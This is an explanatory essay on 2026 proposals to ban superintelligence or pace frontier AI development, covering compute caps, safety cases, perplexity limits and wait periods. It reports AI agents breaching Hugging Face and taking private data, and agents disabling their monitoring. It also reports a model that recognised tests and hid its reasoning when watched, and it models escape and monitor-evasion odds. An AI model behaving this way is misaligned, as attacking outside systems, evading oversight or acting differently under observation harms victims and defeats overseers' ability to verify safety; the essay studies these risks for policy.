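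Another clause goes much further, counting work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. Someone who does this intentionally could go to prison for life, and a useful purpose would be no defence. Many security companies want AI agents that can break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Training a model to do that also makes it better at breaking in without permission, so a London start-up might commit this offence by building a defensive product. An agent that runs a profitable online shop by itself raises the same problem, because acquiring money is also a precursor skill.

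The ban on automated research has the opposite weakness. It applies when an AI system influences the goals or methods of AI research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could comply by having an employee approve every stage, even if the employee didn't understand the proposal. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the precursor skills but not for research, where adding the same words would be an easy improvement.

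Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models, and could forbid the company to watch or to keep the results. This secrecy would make it hard for a company to train a model to pass the test, as developers can when they know a test in advance. It would also make it hard for a company to prove that an inspector had made a mistake. The draft would let the Home Secretary stop a company's work with an emergency direction for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

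The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how the prescribed precautions reduce each risk, review that explanation at least every six months and revise it if necessary. This is a good way to regulate while the science is unfinished, because it calls for evidence that a precaution stops a model from getting better at, say, hacking, which is easier to provide than evidence that a superintelligent system would be safe.

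The bill has little chance of passing. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to get little further, because bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

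Sobel supported a smaller British proposal, an amendment that would give the government a "kill switch" for AI in emergencies but would not ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the amendment could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

### Three limits on training compute

Compute is the easiest precursor to measure, but proposals to cap it set training limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.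 The treaty would forbid training above 10^24 operations and monitor training above 10^22.

The limit determines who is bound and how easily someone could cheat. The number of chips needed to carry out C operations in 100 days is

N = C ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ C ÷ (3.5 × 10^21),

where 4 × 10^14 is roughly the number of operations per second that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in real training, and 8.64 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 100 days. The table assumes that 10^18 operations cost $1 and that each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts.

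| Training limit | Who proposes it | Cost of a run at the limit | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI | $1 million | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | Sanders and Casar, for the pause | $10 million | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^27 | Aguirre | $1 billion | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

Aguirre's limit would apply only to the richest developers, and inspectors could hardly overlook a site that used as much power as a city. MIRI's limit would also apply to start-ups and some universities, and a violator could hide 290 chips in an ordinary office building. A low limit therefore protects more but needs much closer surveillance. MIRI accepts this, and its treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

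The proposals would have treated familiar models differently. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is at more than three times MIRI's limit but could continue under the American pause. Llama 3.1 405B is over the American limit but far below Aguirre's. Nobody has shown that superintelligence becomes possible at any of these limits, so the choice of limit depends on how large a safety margin seems worth the added restrictions.

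Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, so any fixed cap on compute weakens over time. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This closes a gap, but it is the hardest part to enforce because a few people can do such research without a data centre. In the United States, a ban on publishing it would also raise serious free-speech objections.

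Aguirre's cap on running speed is meant to catch systems that get their power from enormous computation while they work. It is generous to efficient models. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, so a system at the cap could in principle produce

10^20 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 1.4 billion tokens per second,

enough for more than 20 million copies working at 50 tokens per second each. About 1,200 agents were enough to cause the trouble at OpenAI in July.

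An earlier American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, proposed a moratorium on data center construction. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, cites warnings from Musk and Amodei among the reasons for it. Officials can see a construction site more easily than a training run, but stopping construction would not limit the use of chips that companies already own.

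### The case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, thinks the leading companies' proposal to slow down would not help. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. He argues that if the companies are building this, a delay would not make it safer, and governments should prohibit it everywhere.

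Miotti's conclusion follows easily because his description already includes the loss of control. The disputed question is whether researchers could learn to control a system far more capable than people. If they could, slowing down would give them time to learn. His argument is still strong for now, because no company has shown that it knows how to control such a system, and a race leaves little time to find out.

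The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, as well as people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Obama.

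A safety theory that convinced most scientists would therefore help to end the Statement's prohibition, whereas the American ban would continue until Congress repealed it. Supporters of a permanent ban can argue that including a condition for lifting it would invite companies to claim every few months that they had met the condition. That is a reason to define the condition carefully, but the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how scientists could reach one about a system that nobody may build.

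Some employees of the leading companies also support the American bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Like Barten's 2020 argument, his requires only that a disaster would be irreversible, not that one is certain.

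### Objections to a ban

The most obvious drawback of banning superintelligence is losing whatever it would have achieved, perhaps including cures for diseases that will kill people in the meantime. Casar hopes to keep the medical breakthroughs while banning the dangerous systems, which is partly realistic. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only a few times 10^21 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so none of the three limits would have affected it. But general models also help scientists, and the pause would stop anyone from training better ones on a large scale. The pause would therefore forgo benefits from its first day, whereas the permanent ban would forgo nothing until somebody was able to build superintelligence.

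Hidden projects are a more serious problem for a low limit than for a high one, because exceeding a low limit takes fewer chips. Criminal penalties help because a secret project needs many skilled people, any of whom could report it. The British draft would protect whistleblowers and let people report accidents without being prosecuted if they had taken the required precautions. Those protections would do little in a country whose government ran the project itself.

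A ban also gives the state more power. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on a conservative site, presents the American bill as an attempt to put AI under government control. Officials who could inspect every large computing facility and halt any project could misuse that power against a political opponent or a company they disliked. They might also be tempted to build superintelligence themselves. The British draft addresses this by binding the Crown, so the ban would also apply to the armed forces and intelligence services. But the Home Secretary would enforce it, and might not thoroughly investigate a secret project that the government had approved.

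RedState also questions the bills' origins. It quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one, and says that one of ControlAI's backers, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic. Legislators should disclose such help, but consulting on a bill is a much smaller role than writing one. Tallinn's investment hardly suggests a selfish motive, because an investor seeking to profit from Anthropic would not fund a campaign to ban what the company is trying to build.

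A further question in the same article is who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the Senate has no authority over Papua New Guinea. The American bill claims no authority abroad and only directs the government to seek international agreements. The British draft also applies only within its own territory, so work done entirely abroad wouldn't break it. A company that directed a foreign training run from London could still be guilty if a substantial part of the organizational work happened in Britain. It could avoid the law by moving the staff who do that work to California, so a British ban without an American one would mostly relocate the work.

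Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the American bill's sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### China and the lead

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to "encourage it, not rein it in". On this view, an American ban would let a rival government get superintelligence first.

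Supporters of a ban reply that no country would benefit from building superintelligence first. Sobel argues that superintelligence threatens everyone because nobody could control it, so a treaty is the only protection. Miotti says the same of a system built in any country. If they are right, a Chinese superintelligence would be a disaster for China too, and the Chinese government has its own reasons not to build one.

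The two sides disagree more about the chance of losing control than about China. In Katja Grace's example of two developers, building alone has a good expected outcome when the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a bad one when it is 70%. Trump's argument depends on a chance near 10%, and Sobel's on one near 70%. A Chinese leader who believed the chance was near 10% would keep building regardless of Sobel's view or an American ban.

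The reply also covers only superintelligence. Weaker systems that people can control could still be valuable for hacking, weapons and industry, and the pause would stop American companies from training many of them. Epoch AI estimates that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by roughly four months, so the United States could lose its lead during a two-year pause if China carried on. China might also slow down somewhat, because its companies learn from American models, but it has enough chips and researchers to continue.

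Congress could ban superintelligence immediately and start the pause only when China and other leading countries accepted the same limit. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A conditional pause would address that objection, but China might delay its answer in the hope of catching up first, or each government might wait for the other.

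### A deal backed by trade limits

Supporters of a treaty have more leverage than campaigners for most arms agreements, because the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Sanders and Casar list export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad, and the British draft calls for a treaty with measures to persuade other countries to join.

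Members could refuse chips to countries that stayed out, and offer chips for permitted uses to countries that joined and accepted inspections. The offer may be more useful with China, which already faces restrictions, so a threat to continue them would change little. Both kinds of pressure will weaken as Chinese companies make better chips, so a government that expected to need the leverage would do better to negotiate early.

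MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a treaty group that tracks chips and checks how their owners use them. Members could also act against a country that appeared to be building superintelligence, even if it had never signed. That threat would make cheating riskier, but acting on it could start the kind of conflict the treaty is meant to prevent, especially if the suspected country has nuclear weapons and the evidence is uncertain. Aguirre suggests building controls into the chips, so that a large cluster would stop working without regular permission. That would require less trust between governments, but it wouldn't affect older chips, and a capable state might learn to disable the controls.

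The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty that had no inspections. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is more modest than a ban. Checking compliance with such an agreement would better prepare inspectors to verify a ban.

The United States and China have discussed AI but haven't agreed to limit its development. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by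 November, Reuters reported. The channel might have helped if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

China's public statements don't show whether it would accept a ban. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Xi's view that AI will "always remain under human control", which could be a goal, a prediction or a reason to think that no ban is needed. In response to an essay by Amodei, a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Sobel wants Britain to put the question to the United States and China in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes all three.

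## Proposals to tie the pace of development to safety evidence

In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies proposed "pacing" as an alternative to a ban. Development would continue only as fast as developers could show that they had it under control. A pacing law could start without the workable safety theory required under the prematurity argument, but officials would still need some evidence to decide when a company may continue.

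### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the letter asked only for the ability to slow down. Someone who considers a restrictive law premature could therefore sign it.

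The letter rests on strong assumptions. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three: that the companies are close to completely automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They are far from certain about these assumptions, but they still want the government to prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

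On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* lists his steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Next, they would agree with governments on common standards that limit the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that companies could legally agree on limits, and four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

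Amodei's model for a speed limit was SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This is a serious problem for a treaty but matters less for a national law, because evaluators inside a company could see what its models were working on. However, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

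### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a condition that depends more directly on evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it harder to build a safety argument for AI than for aircraft or reactors.

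Training is also an unusual subject for a safety case, which is usually an argument that a system is safe "to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). An aircraft maker can write about a finished design, but an AI developer would be writing about a model that changes throughout the training run.

Suppose a developer wants to show that agents in training will not attack anyone outside the company. Its safety case might claim that agents attempt this in 1 run out of 1,000, that the isolation fails in 1 attempt out of 100, and that monitoring misses 1 escape out of 10. With these invented figures, the chance of an undetected escape in a given run is

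1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent good enough at hacking to escape is probably also better than average at disabling the monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. If every agent that escapes also evades the monitoring, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000.

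The three figures also differ in how easily anyone can check them. An inspector can test the isolation by attacking it and the monitoring by staging fake escapes. How often agents will try to escape depends on the goals they acquired in training, which nobody can reliably determine. A safety case can therefore contain fairly solid evidence about the developer's defences but weak evidence about the model.

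OpenAI's guidelines mostly concern who decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior executives would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Their performance reviews would take the safety case and any incidents into account. A run would stop automatically if nobody confirmed an urgent safety alert in time. The company would also track where it had used a model's output, for example to generate training data, so that it could remove the effects if the model proved misaligned.

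The automatic stop would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because staff did respond to the alert of 27 June and then let the test continue. A rule that OpenAI announced in August comes closer to preventing such a breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A legislature could adopt the rule unchanged, and an inspector could check the records to see whether staff followed it.

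The veto is harder to turn into law because everyone who holds it works for the company and gains from its progress. If the law required a safety case, someone outside the company would have to review it and be able to reject it, which would be prior authorization.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. He wanted to base these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

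log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower score. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the scores in the table. The probabilities are the typical (geometric mean) values they imply, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

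| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (future models) | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, while the methods for checking a model's goals get worse. Developers would therefore promise not to pass a certain score until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone is a successor to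 today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

This is a sensible way to act without a complete theory, because the milestone is a particular tool that researchers can try to build and others can test. It gives companies a reason to fund the research, since they can't continue without it. But Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, and he asked for an industry agreement rather than a statute. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

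Using perplexity as a legal trigger would fix one of the main faults of using training compute. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the EU's compute threshold because DeepSeek trained it efficiently, but efficiency would not help a developer avoid a limit on how well its model predicts text. The limit would also apply to a laboratory with no revenue. A developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during training, so it can stop before it reaches the limit.

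However, the perplexity score mostly reflects pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from letting models reason. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would also have allowed GPT-5.2.

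Companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a test text into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80, for a total of 800. A rival that splits the text into 800 longer tokens and predicts it equally well gets

800 ÷ 800 = 1.00,

which looks about as weak as GPT-3.5. A regulator could solve this by dividing the total by the number of characters. It would also have to choose the text and keep it secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on that text and stay within the law while the model remained just as good at hacking.

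On 30 November Altman and Brockman supported the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want people's ability to monitor the models to be the condition for passing the first threshold. They also want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, since something far beyond human understanding could be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned. A theory of alignment would therefore not be enough to lift their limits.

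### Amodei's five principles

On the same day, Amodei published a second part of his essay, proposing five principles for legislation. He would apply them to companies whose models are at or near the highest current capability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
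2. Government agencies, or outside assessors they license, test and audit the models. Officials can block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Officials can block a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

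In June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing like that for aircraft. The November principles go further than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October because they would let officials act through an administrative procedure as well as through a judge, and would leave states free to be stricter in most areas.

The fourth principle is the newest, and the only one that doesn't require anyone to judge a model. Amodei says companies have used AI in AI research for years, for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, so banning all such use would make little sense. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement with no human involvement or understanding. The wait would give researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei's comparison to a "control rod", the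 part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

If W is the wait in days and T is the number of days a model needs to help build its successor once the wait is over, the number of generations in a year is

G = 365 ÷ (W + T).

Even if building took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about 6 generations a year (365 ÷ 60), and a 90-day wait about 4 (365 ÷ 90). The table shows generations per year for a fast and a slow building time under each wait, including the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily.

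| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 60-day wait would triple the length of a 30-day cycle but make a 120-day cycle only one and a half times as long. So the rule would slow companies relatively little while people still do much of the work, and would slow them most if AI made the cycle very short, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

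The formula assumes that work on the successor stops during the wait, but a company could continue that work with its staff and older models, and could finish another model before the wait ended. The rule limits how quickly one improvement can contribute to the next, not how many models a company trains.

A statute would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities", Amodei's phrase for the models that must wait. If a 10% improvement didn't count, a company could make ten in a row without waiting and end up with a model about 2.6 times as good on the same measure (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

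Mynavi News reports that during the 14-day period in Anthropic's own trial, the company will still use a model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. This exception is reasonable, but safety and capability research overlap, so evaluators would have to decide which projects count as safety work.

### What safety science can show

The other four principles depend on what risk assessments, tests and audits can establish. Testers can find holes in a developer's defences, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. They can also often show that a model is dangerous, for example by getting it to break into a computer, but it is much harder to show that a model is safe.

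OpenAI's evidence about Astra illustrates this. In a test that the company built from July's hardest tasks, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems. Suppose that the test consisted of 300 runs. If the true rate of attacks were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99^300 ≈ 5%,

so a clean result can't comfortably rule out a rate of 1%. In 10,000 runs, about the scale on which OpenAI uses agents, that would mean 100 attempted attacks. More runs would help, if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary work.

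There is reason to doubt that it does. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that researchers found Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If only the tests that Astra failed to recognize are informative, about 150 of the 300 clean runs count, too few to rule out a rate of 2%. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that wants AI development to slow down, adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

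OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and Altman and Brockman describe this as a general result of models becoming more capable. This is a problem for any law that makes further development conditional on safety evidence, because officials may have less evidence about each new model, even though the decision about it will be more important than the last.

The companies hope that AI will speed up safety research too. In an experiment at Anthropic, automated researchers mitigated ten chosen failures. This is evidence that AI agents can do useful safety work when someone has identified a problem and can measure whether it is fixed. It doesn't show that they can find unknown failures, or correct failures in a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Hubinger says Anthropic lacks a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and the experiment doesn't supply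 one.

### Whether officials should approve models one at a time

One response to this gap is to reject approval altogether. Westover and Sheffield argue that officials who approve models case by case will end up blessing unsafe ones. Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and the tests catch 60% of the dangerous ones without wrongly rejecting any others. Officials approve 80 safe models and 8 dangerous ones, so the share of dangerous models falls from 20% to

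8 ÷ 88 ≈ 9%.

The tests have cut the risk by more than half. But a developer whose model fails will usually adjust it and try again. If the adjustments remove only the signs of danger, and each attempt has the same independent 40% chance of passing, then after three attempts a dangerous model has passed with a probability of

1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%.

About 16 of the 20 dangerous models would then be approved, making up about 17% (16 ÷ 96) of all approved models. The public would face almost as much danger as before, and the dangerous models that were approved would be officially certified as safe.

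The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also opposes tying the pace of development to safety cases for now. Lifland (2026) writes for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that capping the compute companies may use for AI research would be more promising than blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Officials could enforce the cap by measuring how companies use their chips, without having to judge a model's goals.

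The best reply is that somebody has to decide whether to train and release a model. If officials don't, the company will, and it has more to gain from saying yes. Lifland accepts this and expects decisions to be disputed under any procedure, given the state of the science, but he still wants the government to be able to block a model. A cap also needs a rule for when to raise it, and if that rule depends on safety, someone will have to make the same assessment later.

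Officials could reduce the problem of repeated attempts by using tests the developer hasn't seen and requiring the developer to find the cause of a failure before resubmitting a model. The officials' approval, like that of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, should mean only that they found no reason to stop the model.

### Whether a slower pace is enough

Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and that a slower pace and better testing will give them time to do so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

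Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it or how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. He also doubts that risk assessments will restrain a company that wants to evade them. He thinks Anthropic has already shown how a company could do this, by writing one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own. Embedded evaluators could expose such a gap, but that would help only if someone had the power to act on their findings.

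The critic Andrew Yoon replies that the waits are too short. Lifland has tried to calculate how much the waits would achieve. In his model, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to automating nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
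| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is somewhat too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. These estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and nobody has observed the kind of automation it describes. But even if the true delays were twice as long, they would be short compared with the many years he thinks researchers need.

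Amodei can answer that the wait would only start at 60 to 90 days, and that the agency in charge could extend it "substantially". This is a good answer if the agency is willing to use that power. For each extension, it would have to say that a particular model needed more study, with little evidence to cite and while the company lost money every day. Legislators could make this easier by reversing the default, so that the wait continued until the evaluators had answered a set list of questions about the model.

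China is the other weakness in Amodei's plan. Lifland argues that a national law can't be enough because the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown that safety requires. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

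Amodei would protect the lead with stricter export controls on chips. The New Indian Express cites a model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between a leader and a follower. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it expects to lose more from a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents with the Chinese government may do more to prevent a sprint than export controls would. However, the model is simplified, and having fewer chips would still slow the follower down.

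Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, thinks none of these measures goes far enough. He responded to Amodei's essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should make society better able to withstand harm from AI rather than restrict its development. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly even when a technology improves fast. This would give governments time to respond to problems as they appeared.

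They also think that restrictions can make society more fragile. If the law allows only a few companies to build advanced models, everyone depends on those companies, and one failure or theft could affect the whole world. Defences can work no matter who built the model. For example, repairing a security flaw stops an attack through it by OpenAI's agents, a Chinese open model or a start-up below every legal threshold. Building resilience therefore doesn't require lawmakers to decide which developers to bind, and it gives some protection against the small developers and foreign governments that a national law can't easily control.

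Narayanan and Kapoor support measures that would reduce uncertainty, such as transparency and incident reporting. They would also strengthen defences where attackers have to act, for example by improving email filters against fraudulent messages.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws a similar conclusion from the history of environmental policy. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than campaigners suppose. It doesn't dismiss the Hugging Face breach, but says that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

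The breach gives resilience some support, because Hugging Face contained the attack by itself, but only after the agents had taken private data.

Barten makes the most important reply, which is that the first serious failure may be irreversible. Irreversible harm is unlikely from fraud and most cyberattacks. It is more likely from an engineered pandemic, because building vaccine factories and stockpiling equipment takes years, and more likely still from a system that could plan around the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a system is speculative, and that a drastic policy designed for it would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Their case is strongest if progress is gradual. If AI research becomes largely automated in 2027 or 2028, as some of the companies expect, society may not have the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor count on.

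A government can pursue both resilience and pacing, since the months gained by a wait can be used to repair software and prepare hospitals. Because a wait helps only if somebody uses the time, a law could require the agency that extends it to publish what the government and the company will do with the extra days.
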